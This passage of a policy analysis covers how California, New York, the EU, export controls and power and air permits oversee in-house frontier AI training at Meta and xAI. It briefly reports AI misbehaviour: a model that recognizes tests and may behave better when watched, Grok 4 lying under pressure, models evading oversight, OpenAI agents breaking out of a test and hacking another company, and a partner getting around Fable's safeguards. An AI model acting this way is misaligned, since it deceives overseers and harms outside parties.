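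New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the act "closely tracks" the California law in many respects. New York's act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This may be the most useful difference for oversight, because the department could plausibly use that power to ask developers for information that California doesn't collect.

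The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models that a developer places on the European market. Its strictest rules for them apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak would reach that total in about three days. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the physical infrastructure behind it. For Meta, that infrastructure would include its own data centers.

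| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | more than 10^26 operations | same as California | more than 10^25 for the strictest rules |
| Revenue test | $500 million for most duties | same as California | none |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | without undue delay |
| Enforcer | attorney general | attorney general, with a new office at the financial regulator | European Commission |
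| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

The New York fines and 72-hour deadline are those Hochul announced in December 2025. In Europe, models already on the market in August 2025 must comply by August 2027. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

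California's maximum fine equals about two minutes of Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A European fine of three percent of Meta's 2025 revenue would be about $6 billion. Only the European fine is large enough to affect Meta's decisions directly, though a lawsuit by a state attorney general could embarrass the company and force it to disclose documents.

### Who counts the operations

Outsiders can't confirm that SB 53 applies to Meta. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Llama 4 Behemoth, a larger model that Meta previewed in April 2025, would take about 5 × 10^25, using a rule of thumb based on parameters and training data. Both figures are well above the European threshold but below California's. Meta hasn't disclosed the size of its Muse models. Zuckerberg has called Muse Wonder a frontier model, but that description has no legal effect.

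Meta has very likely crossed California's threshold of 10^26 operations by now, because it has many times the chips needed for a training run of that size. This is an inference from Meta's computing capacity and doesn't show how Meta used it. The evidence is clearer for xAI, since independent estimates put some Grok models above the threshold.

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the state how many operations a model took to train. The report that comes with a new model must cover its languages, types of output, intended uses and risk assessments, but need not cover its computing. California's legislature seems to have seen the problem, because from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, with the aim of making them "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

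Under the California law, a developer that trains a model in stages must add the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. The US Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal left open how to count such training.

European law requires more. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 training operations, and must keep technical documents that include the total. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines call for developers to estimate that total before the main training run starts. Developers can calculate it from the chips used or from the model's size and data, and the estimate needs to be accurate to within 30 percent.

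Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak. That takes about 1.03 × 10^26 operations, just over California's threshold. If the company reports 35 percent instead, the reported total falls to 9.0 × 10^25, and the model is exempt. A cloud provider's invoice would at least show how many chips the company used and for how many days. When the company trains on its own computers, it supplies all of these numbers itself, and it benefits from a low total.

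An agency in this position needs some reason to doubt the figure before it investigates. It can also punish a company for lying. The EU can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests. California bars false statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with a company's own framework, but a false computing total might not count as either.

An employee could give the agency a reason to investigate. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. These provisions resemble the whistleblower program that Heim and colleagues recommended for developers that supply their own computing. But the law covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Engineers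 who schedule jobs on a cluster, and so know how long a run lasted, may not qualify, in which case they would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

### The code of practice and the companies' frameworks

The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the AI Act. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

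The law still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the code. Meta has to show by other means that it complies, and the Commission has warned that companies outside the code may get more requests for information. If the Commission does send more requests, it could learn more about Meta than about a company that signed.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and called the copyright rules an overreach. The chapter on transparency, which xAI didn't sign, contains a standard form in which developers record a model's training time, computing and energy use. xAI still has to document these under the Act. But the company's partial signature leaves out the chapter that would be most useful for checking the size of an in-house run.

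Both companies have published safety frameworks. Meta's first, in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta committed to keep any "high" risk model inside the company and to stop developing any "critical" risk model, one that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. Meta adopted a new framework in 2026 and described its test results when it released Muse Spark that April. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognized tests as tests more often than any other model it had examined. That weakens the results, since a model may behave better when it detects a test.

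xAI released a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline for the final version, and published it in August. The final version set a numerical limit for dishonesty: a model should lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it believes when under pressure. Grok 4 lied in 43 percent of cases, so it passed. Under SB 53 the state can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, but a limit this lenient would be very hard to break.

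xAI also released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a report on its safety tests, and published one six weeks later. SB 53 wasn't yet in force. A large developer that did the same in California today would violate the law, because the report must come out no later than the model.

Outside groups have rated both companies poorly. The Future of Life Institute gave each of them a D in its AI Safety Index in July 2025 and again in December. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored Meta's risk management at 22 percent and xAI's at 18 percent in mid-2025, though Anthropic, the leader, got only 35 percent. The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave Meta 31 out of 100 and xAI 14. These ratings are based mostly on what the companies disclose, so a developer that kept good practices secret would score badly. They can't show whether Meta follows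 its framework during a training run that nobody outside the company knows about.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can make extensive use of a model without releasing it, by having it write code, run experiments and help train its successor. The model can also pose risks before release, for instance if it has wide access to the company's computers and gets around the controls on it, or if someone steals its weights.

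SB 53 covers some of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. A large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally" and how it handles the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. Every three months, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. If SB 53 covers Meta, these duties apply to a Muse model running in Ohio even if Meta never releases it.

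The duty has several weak points. A developer may replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses. It sends only summaries of its assessments, and a developer that does few assessments will have little to summarize. Three months is also long compared with a training run, so a developer with as many chips as Anthropic rents from SpaceX could train a new model and start using it well before its next summary was due.

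The definition of a critical safety incident leaves another gap, because it covers theft of a model's weights only if the theft causes death or injury. If an intruder copied the weights of an unreleased Grok model and nobody was hurt, SpaceX wouldn't have to report the theft under that part of the definition. The definition does cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

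The EU's AI Act covers models placed on the market and excludes research and development before that point. One of its recitals (explanatory passages) also exempts a model that a company develops and uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A recital can't create a duty by itself, so a model that only American staff use, on computers in Tennessee, is probably outside the Act. If Meta built such a model into a service for Europeans, the Act would probably apply even if Meta never offered the model separately.

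| Stage | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | no notice | notice within two weeks, if the developer plans to offer the model in Europe |
| Internal use only | confidential summaries of risk assessments | probably nothing |
| Release | public report | documents for the regulator, a public summary of training data, continuing risk management |

The two laws therefore work best at different stages, and they also differ in who gets the information. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that SB 53 makes developers publish material that the European rules send directly to regulators. For internal use, however, California keeps the summaries secret. The public will see little about internal deployment except yearly state reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints. These reports must be anonymized, and the first are due by January 2027.

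### Enforcement and federal preemption

As of December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission appears to have penalized Meta or xAI under these laws. Both have acted against Musk's companies under other laws. In January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating Grok's sexualized images of real people, and the Commission opened a case against X over Grok under its rules for online platforms. The public could see those images, so regulators could act without knowing how xAI had trained the model.

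A case against OpenAI comes closer to in-house development. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company's platform. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that Bonta later served a subpoena on OpenAI while continuing to monitor the whole industry's compliance with state law. He sued in November, and his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. If a court accepts that development and testing can break state law, the state could bring a similar case against Meta or SpaceX. But Bonta acted after an attack on an outside company, and he might never learn of a failure that stayed inside a private cluster.

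Four nonprofits have sued Meta and SpaceX, along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a general California law against unfair business practices, because only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties. If the case goes ahead, the nonprofits' lawyers could demand internal documents about training that no regulator has requested.

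California is also trying to build up outside checks on AI. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that on September 9, 2026, Newsom signed one law that sets criteria for independent AI verification organizations and another that creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029. The registry law bars unregistered people from doing certain audits, but it doesn't force Meta to hire an auditor. Later that month, Newsom ordered state agencies to write new safety rules that would revive parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Those rules could eventually matter more to Meta and xAI than the audit laws.

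Congress could still cancel much of this. Under its own terms, SB 53 gives way to federal law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal them. A bipartisan House draft would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither draft appears to have become law by December 2026.

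For Meta and xAI, the Senate approach could be stricter than what it replaced, since SB 53 does not let any California official block a model. The House approach could leave a gap, because California would lose its quarterly summaries for three years unless the federal law had its own rules on internal use. Three years is a long time when developers release several generations of models in a single year.

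### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in June 2025. They argued that the law should apply to companies that do frontier development, such as those that spend $1 billion or more a year on AI research and development. Such a company would have duties for its work as a whole, whichever models it trained and however it trained them.

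They argued in part that training computation has become a worse guide to a model's abilities. A model can perform better by using more computation when it answers a question, so a threshold based on the training run may miss a capable model and cover a weaker one. They also argued that many risks come from a company's practices rather than a single model, including how it guards its weights, uses unreleased models and combines several models. A rule triggered by a single finished model tends to apply too late to address these risks.

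This approach suits in-house developers well because auditors check the spending of public companies, while nobody outside Meta checks how many operations it took to train a Muse model. Meta and SpaceX would both far exceed $1 billion, and neither could avoid the rules by splitting a training run or reporting a low share of peak speed. SB 53 already goes partway. It uses a threshold for operations to define a frontier developer but assigns the main duties by company revenue, and the framework applies to the company's practices as well as its models.

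The main objection is that a small company could build a dangerous model. Newsom made a similar complaint when he vetoed the 2024 bill. According to Xinhua's summary, he faulted it for setting standards by model size without adequately considering whether systems were used in high-risk settings. Company size is an even rougher guide to risk than model size. According to SB 53's own findings, models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need another law. A company rule can also cover too much. Meta spends heavily on systems that rank advertisements, and it would be hard to separate this spending from work on Muse in a way that Meta couldn't adjust to its advantage.

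These objections are stronger against a company trigger for the whole industry than against one for only Meta and xAI. A government could use spending to identify the largest developers and keep a threshold based on operations or abilities to cover the rest. The more serious limitation is that the trigger only determines who has duties. Once Meta is covered, someone still has to check whether its safety statements are true.

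Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed that problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

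Evaluators inside the company could provide much of the oversight that is missing when there is no cloud provider. If they could see the job schedule and power records at Colossus or Hyperion, they could compare these with the company's reports. Heim and colleagues compare in-house computing to a corporation that runs its own bank, and large banks already have government examiners working on their premises. But the evaluators would need to answer to someone other than the company and have access to the cluster as well as the finished model.

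The proposed wait targets internal deployment, which the three existing laws mostly leave to the developer's judgment. The delay would be substantial, since a large cluster can finish a run of 10^26 operations in less time. A company could start using a model for research without any visible sign, so the wait would be hard to enforce from outside and depends on the evaluators.

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic might well benefit from rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. That complaint applies less to Meta and SpaceX, which are large enough to pay for any of these measures. They have more reason to worry about who would decide that a training run was too risky, and whether a competitor had influenced the decision.

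### The Fable 5 order

The US government has already forced frontier models offline without a law written for the purpose. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Two weeks later, Commerce allowed a small group of security organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by July 1, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

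Commerce relied on export controls. It sent an "is informed" letter, notifying one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, with no public comment. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The military-intelligence rule fits the order badly, because the order covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries.

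The order's legal weak point is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. An employee who handles the model's weights has probably received the technology, but a customer who types a question sees only the answer, not the weights or the source code. Commerce has said in the past that potential access isn't a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could argue that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting many of its answers. But the rules don't treat compiled software as a release of this kind, even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

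A company sued on June 23 to challenge the order, but the government lifted the controls a week later. The legal question also matters for Meta and SpaceX, because Commerce could send them the same kind of letter. Its power doesn't depend on who owns the chips or whether there is a cloud provider. Meta would face the same practical problem as Anthropic. Even if it offered Muse only in the United States and Canada, most of its users in Canada and some in the United States would be foreign nationals.

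Commerce would have a stronger case with an unreleased model, because only employees have access and some of them handle the weights. A letter could bar Meta's foreign researchers from an internal Muse model. That would badly disrupt the work and might exclude the people best able to fix whatever worried the government, but American staff could still train and use the model. An order would also work poorly for Llama, because the export rules exempt published software and anyone can already download the weights.

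The government also has to learn of a problem before it can act. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein notes that the partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. So a cloud provider seems to have raised the alarm by testing Fable's behavior, not by checking a customer's identity or adding up its chip-hours. Outsiders could test a released version of Grok or Muse in the same way, but not a model that SpaceX or Meta kept to itself.

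Anthropic disputed the finding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the technique had exposed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyberattack abilities. He also describes an existing feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so it is unclear whether the government would treat Meta or SpaceX the same way on the same evidence.

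## Power, air and building permits in Memphis, Southaven and Louisiana

SB 53 doesn't let any California official block a model, but an air regulator can refuse a permit for the gas turbines that power its training. Local, state and federal bodies have ruled on the power supply of both Colossus sites and Meta's Hyperion. As of December 2026, none appears to have shut down a site. But in Memphis and Southaven, xAI had to commit to cleaner turbines, and Mississippi's regulator recorded more than twice as many turbines as xAI had publicly acknowledged.

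### Memphis: 35 turbines and a permit for 15

When xAI started the first Colossus cluster in September 2024, the grid could supply only part of the power it needed. The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company whose board must approve new loads above 100 megawatts. The board approved 150 megawatts for xAI that November. The board had to decide whether the grid could carry the load without making service less reliable for other customers. That depended on how much power xAI wanted and when, not on what its computers would do.

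xAI made up the difference with gas turbines mounted on trailers. In early 2025 it applied to the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, to run 15 turbines. Four months later the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm, flew over the site twice and found 35, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. County officials maintained that the turbines needed no permit, although the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had long held that such machines do, as Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports.

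SELC then threatened to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. In July 2025 the county approved 15 turbines totaling about 247 megawatts. The permit required "best available control technology", which legally means the largest cut in pollution that a regulator judges achievable after weighing costs. For these turbines, that meant a catalyst system that removes most of the nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog.

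The NAACP and a local group appealed. In December 2025 the county's air pollution board voted 6 to 1 to dismiss the appeal as moot, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*, an unsigned compilation. Moot means there was no live dispute left to decide, so the board never ruled on whether xAI should have had a permit from the start.

The permit made the remaining turbines cleaner without interrupting training. It may also have moved some of the pollution to Mississippi. An SELC attorney told Scientific American that the temporary turbines left Memphis around the time similar ones appeared in Mississippi. The magazine also reports that in August 2026 the city council gave preliminary backing to a moratorium on new data centers that would let existing ones keep running.

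### Southaven: a power plant across the state line

Colossus II is in Memphis too, but most of its power comes from turbines about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. On July 25, 2025, xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that it planned to start with temporary turbines there. The department replied four days later, in a two-paragraph letter, that the turbines were exempt from air permits because each would stay on a trailer and leave within 12 months.

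xAI had 18 turbines on site by the end of August 2025 and said in January 2026 that it was running 27. State regulators counted 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 in July.

The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that this was illegal. Under Mississippi's air rules, which the EPA has approved and federal courts can enforce, almost any new stationary source of pollution needs a permit before construction begins. A "major" source, one that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, needs a stricter permit that requires the best available controls. The NAACP calculates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times that threshold.

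The exemption therefore depended on whether the turbines were "mobile sources". Mississippi's rules exempt mobile sources but don't define the term. EPA regulations define it as motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and nonroad engines, and the EPA treats large gas turbines as stationary even when they sit on trailers. The smallest turbine model at Southaven is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds. The NAACP also argued that a major source isn't exempt just because it is temporary.

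Meanwhile, xAI applied for a permit for a permanent power plant. The state's review took about seven months, with some pressure from management. Our Tupelo's *State board approves xAI permit, Southaven community left with dread* (2026) quotes a December 2025 email in which a permit official told the EPA that "upper management" wanted the draft out for public comment by mid-January. More than 300 people came to the public hearing, and every speaker opposed the permit. On March 10, 2026, the state's Permit Board approved it for 41 turbines totaling about 1,200 megawatts.

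The permit should greatly reduce air pollution per megawatt. The permanent plant would emit about 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 0.35 tons per megawatt. The first 27 temporary turbines, with at least 495 megawatts of capacity by the NAACP's estimate, could emit about 3.5 tons per megawatt, ten times as much. The plant will also let xAI keep training on a similar scale for years. Environmental groups are challenging the permit.

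### The July agreement

The permanent turbines were late, and the first temporary ones would reach their 12-month limit on August 1, 2026. On July 30, the state and xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech signed the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026). It lets 13 turbines with pollution controls stay past the 12-month limit, until December 31, and sets a removal date for each of the others. xAI can't bring in more temporary turbines, and it must report every two weeks on which turbines it has switched off. If it breaks a condition, the turbine involved loses its exemption and needs a permit.

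The order contains the most detailed public record of the site's power supply. It lists each turbine's model, capacity, emission controls, arrival date and removal date. The turbines' combined capacity is 1,776 megawatts, of which the company expected about 1,702 in local conditions.

The list also shows that outsiders had made close estimates without it. The first 27 turbines on it have an expected output of 505 megawatts, close to the NAACP's figure of 495. An aerial photograph from April 14, 2026 showed 33 turbines, while the list puts 37 on site by that date, though some of these may not have been set up yet. The outsiders' bigger problem was that the fleet had more than doubled by July.

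SuperTalk Mississippi reported that 11 turbines had been switched off by the end of August, as the schedule required. If xAI has kept to the schedule, 58 turbines totaling about 1,486 megawatts could still be running in early December. Of those, 16 must stop by the end of the year, and the other 42, totaling 1,200 megawatts, have deadlines between March and July 2027.

### The lawsuit and Grok's military value

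The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026 and asked in May for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the turbines during the case. The Clean Air Act lets private groups bring such cases, called citizen suits, even when the state sees no violation.

In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. A Pentagon official told the court that Grok "provides critical support" for the military and that US forces had used it in recent attacks on Iran, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Mississippi's governor warned of harm to the state's economy. xAI said that without the Southaven plant Grok "would largely cease to function", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026).

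On October 19, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the head of the EPA could join the case but that the government couldn't end a citizen suit on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government does have this power (Moltzen, 2026). On October 30, Brown denied xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines aren't mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts, and that the state's 2025 letter doesn't bind the court (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026).

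That ruling removes xAI's main defense but doesn't decide whether the company broke the law, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out. The court postponed an injunction hearing planned for August 24. In late November, Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, listed no injunction on its case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

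An injunction would matter far more to xAI than a fine. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the first 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum fine for running them during the seven months it took to get the permanent permit would be about $716 million. Cleanview, an energy-data firm, estimates that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 495 megawatts would bring in $2.9 billion to $3.5 billion over the same seven months. Revenue isn't profit, but xAI had a strong financial reason not to wait for the permit.

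The xAI and Pentagon statements also show why a site that is already running is hard to halt. Before granting a preliminary injunction, a judge has to weigh the harm it would cause against the harm of refusing it, and consider the public interest. Refusing the turbines before August 2025 would have delayed a new data center, but a shutdown a year later could have cut off a model that the military was using.

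### Louisiana: a rate case about gas plants

For Meta's Hyperion data center in Richland Parish, by contrast, the local utility, Entergy Louisiana, is building the power plants. The main decision therefore fell to the Louisiana Public Service Commission, whose five elected members regulate utilities. In late 2024 Entergy asked the commission to approve three gas plants with a combined capacity of about 2,262 megawatts, two of them near the data center.

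The commission had to decide whether the plants served the "public convenience and necessity", which in practice meant whether Entergy needed the capacity and whether its customers would bear a fair share of the cost. The biggest argument was over what would happen if Meta left. Its power contract runs for 15 years, but a gas plant can last 30 years or more, so other customers could end up paying for plants built for Meta.

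The commission approved the plants 4 to 1 on August 20, 2025. Entergy had to disclose their size, location and estimated cost, but some of the terms of the contract with Meta stayed confidential. Meta had signed the contract through a subsidiary and was not a party to the case, so opponents could question Entergy's witnesses about the cost of serving Meta but had little chance to ask Meta about its plans.

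The approval doesn't seem to have delayed the data center, since Meta had started construction in December 2024. A refusal would have left Meta with a half-built site and a serious shortage of power. In March 2026 Meta and Entergy agreed on seven more gas plants, totaling about 5.2 gigawatts, which needed separate approval.

| Decision | Body | Capacity | Question it had to answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
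| Memphis grid power, November 2024 | TVA board | 150 MW | Can the grid carry the load? | Cluster already running |
| Memphis air permit, July 2025 | Shelby County Health Department | 247 MW | Are the emissions low enough? | Fewer, cleaner turbines |
| Southaven air permit, March 2026 | Mississippi Permit Board | about 1,200 MW | Are the emissions low enough? | Cleaner permanent plant |
| Southaven agreement, July 2026 | Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality | 1,776 MW | When must the temporary turbines leave? | Removal dates |
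| Hyperion gas plants, August 2025 | Louisiana Public Service Commission | 2,262 MW | Does Entergy need them, at a fair cost? | Power secured for the site |

### What a permit office can ask

A government agency has only the powers that a law gives it. The Clean Air Act concerns pollution, so Mississippi can ask how much nitrogen oxide a turbine emits and whether its pollution controls work. It doesn't need Grok's training schedule for either, and if it demanded the schedule, xAI could ask a court to block the demand. The Louisiana commission could perhaps ask how steadily Meta would use power, because that affects the cost of serving it. But it would have no reason to ask whether Meta was training Muse or ranking advertisements.

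Land-use law doesn't help much either. It governs what a company can build, how tall the building can be, and often how much noise and traffic it can cause. xAI chose a vacant factory in an industrial park for Colossus 1, so planners had less to decide. In Southaven, one alderman told Scientific American that he had signed a nondisclosure agreement a few days before the project became public. An official bound by such an agreement may know that a large data center is coming but can't warn residents or consult outside experts.

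These limits also apply to the power to halt a site. A regulator can withdraw an air permit if a plant pollutes too much, but not because the model in the data center has become dangerous. A company can satisfy the regulator by installing better filters. The NAACP has asked for pollution controls, permits and penalties, and xAI could meet all these demands while training any model it chooses.

### Generating power on site

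A company that generates its own power can avoid the wait for new power lines and substations, which often takes years. It may also not need a utility regulator's approval. These regulators mainly protect customers who can't choose their supplier, and nobody but xAI pays for the electricity from its turbines. Southaven therefore had no hearing like Louisiana's on whether the power was needed and who should pay for it.

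In exchange, the company becomes responsible for a source of air pollution. If Memphis had bought all of Colossus II's power from TVA, TVA would have had to get the permits for any new gas plant. Because xAI runs the turbines itself, the NAACP could sue the company directly.

On-site power can also divide oversight of a site between governments. Mississippi regulates the Southaven turbines but has no authority over the computers in Tennessee. Shelby County regulates air pollution in Memphis but not at the Southaven plant a mile away, and neither government has a clear view of the whole project.

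More developers may follow xAI in building their own power plants. In March 2026 the White House introduced a voluntary pledge, which xAI signed, in which AI companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" the power their data centers need so that other customers' bills don't rise. If companies respond by building their own plants, air regulators will make more of these decisions and utility regulators will make fewer.

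### Using permits to require AI reports

A large cluster can't run without power, so a legislature could require developers to report on their AI work before they get it. For example, a state could refuse any new power supply above 100 megawatts for a data center until the developer had filed a report with an AI agency on the cluster's computing capacity and any plans for frontier training. This would also cover in-house training at Meta and SpaceX.

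Applications for power plants could also give regulators early notice. Entergy applied for the Hyperion plants about ten months before the vote and expected them to start operating only in 2028 and 2029, so its application gave much earlier notice than the six-month forecast in the 2024 federal proposal would. Southaven is less encouraging, because xAI started running turbines there months before it had any permit. The condition would have to apply to the data center's use of power from any source, or a company could avoid it by bringing in its own turbines.

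Utility regulators and air-quality engineers wouldn't need to know much about AI if they only had to check for a receipt from the AI agency. Someone would still have to read the reports. New York is setting up an office that could do this, but Tennessee, Mississippi and Louisiana don't appear to have an equivalent.

Competition between states is a more serious problem. Southaven's mayor expected the project to bring the city, county and schools about $60 million in extra revenue, and Mississippi's governor called the $20 billion expansion the largest private investment in the state's history. Officials who want that money have little reason to impose rules that a neighboring state doesn't. xAI reportedly considered eight locations before choosing Memphis, and its turbines in Southaven show that a developer can easily put part of a project across a state line.

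The Memphis case suggests that speed can matter more to a developer than taxes. According to the city's mayor, xAI asked for none of the property-tax breaks that Memphis usually gives to industry. Requiring a short report probably wouldn't drive such a company away, but a waiting period of several months might. A developer couldn't escape a federal reporting duty by choosing another state.

The last objection is that environmental law should deal with the environment. If people who wanted to slow AI brought pollution cases as a pretext, courts might become more suspicious of real pollution claims. Residents could also lose out if campaigners gave up cleaner air in a settlement to get information about training. Conversely, the federal government has tried to end a pollution case in Southaven because it valued the AI model. In both situations, AI policy would decide how much pollution people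 near the plant breathe.

A separate AI reporting law could avoid most of this. The air regulator would judge emissions by the usual standard, and another agency would judge the report. The two reviews would be linked only in that the site couldn't draw power until both agencies had what they needed.

### Disclosure of power use

Some governments already require data centers to disclose their power use, though for reasons unrelated to AI training. A 2025 Texas law requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to tell their utility about similar requests they have made elsewhere in the state, so that planners don't count one project several times. The European Union requires data centers of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use every year. The U.S. Energy Information Administration began pilot surveys of data centers' energy use in 2026. But the 2024 reporting proposal stalled,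 and no federal rule appears to require companies to report how much computing capacity a site has.

States have recently focused more on pausing construction, and at least 15 have considered restrictions or pauses on new data centers. About half of those proposals have failed. Maine's governor vetoed an 18-month moratorium, while New York's governor ordered the first statewide pause on new large data centers in July 2026. A pause can keep new clusters from being built but doesn't give the state any information about those already running.

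Power disclosure would be more useful for AI oversight if it were frequent. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month, and an annual total would mix that month with eleven others. Monthly figures could at least show whether a site had been running near full power that month. They would also be hard for a company to falsify if the utility supplied them, but at Southaven the company that uses the power also generates it.

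## Measuring a private cluster from outside: chip sales, satellite images and company filings

Researchers can photograph Meta's and SpaceX's data centers from above without the companies' permission and estimate a cluster's size from its cooling equipment. Chip sellers know roughly how many chips they delivered, and SpaceX gave investors chip counts when it sold shares to the public. From these sources, an outsider can estimate a fairly good upper limit on how much training a site could do, but can learn very little about what the site is training.

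### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI keeps a public database of 96 large AI data centers. It finds them through news reports, permits, company statements and satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

The cooling units are the most useful for estimating size. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where it is hard to hide. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into the amount of heat the units can remove. Epoch AI then calculates:

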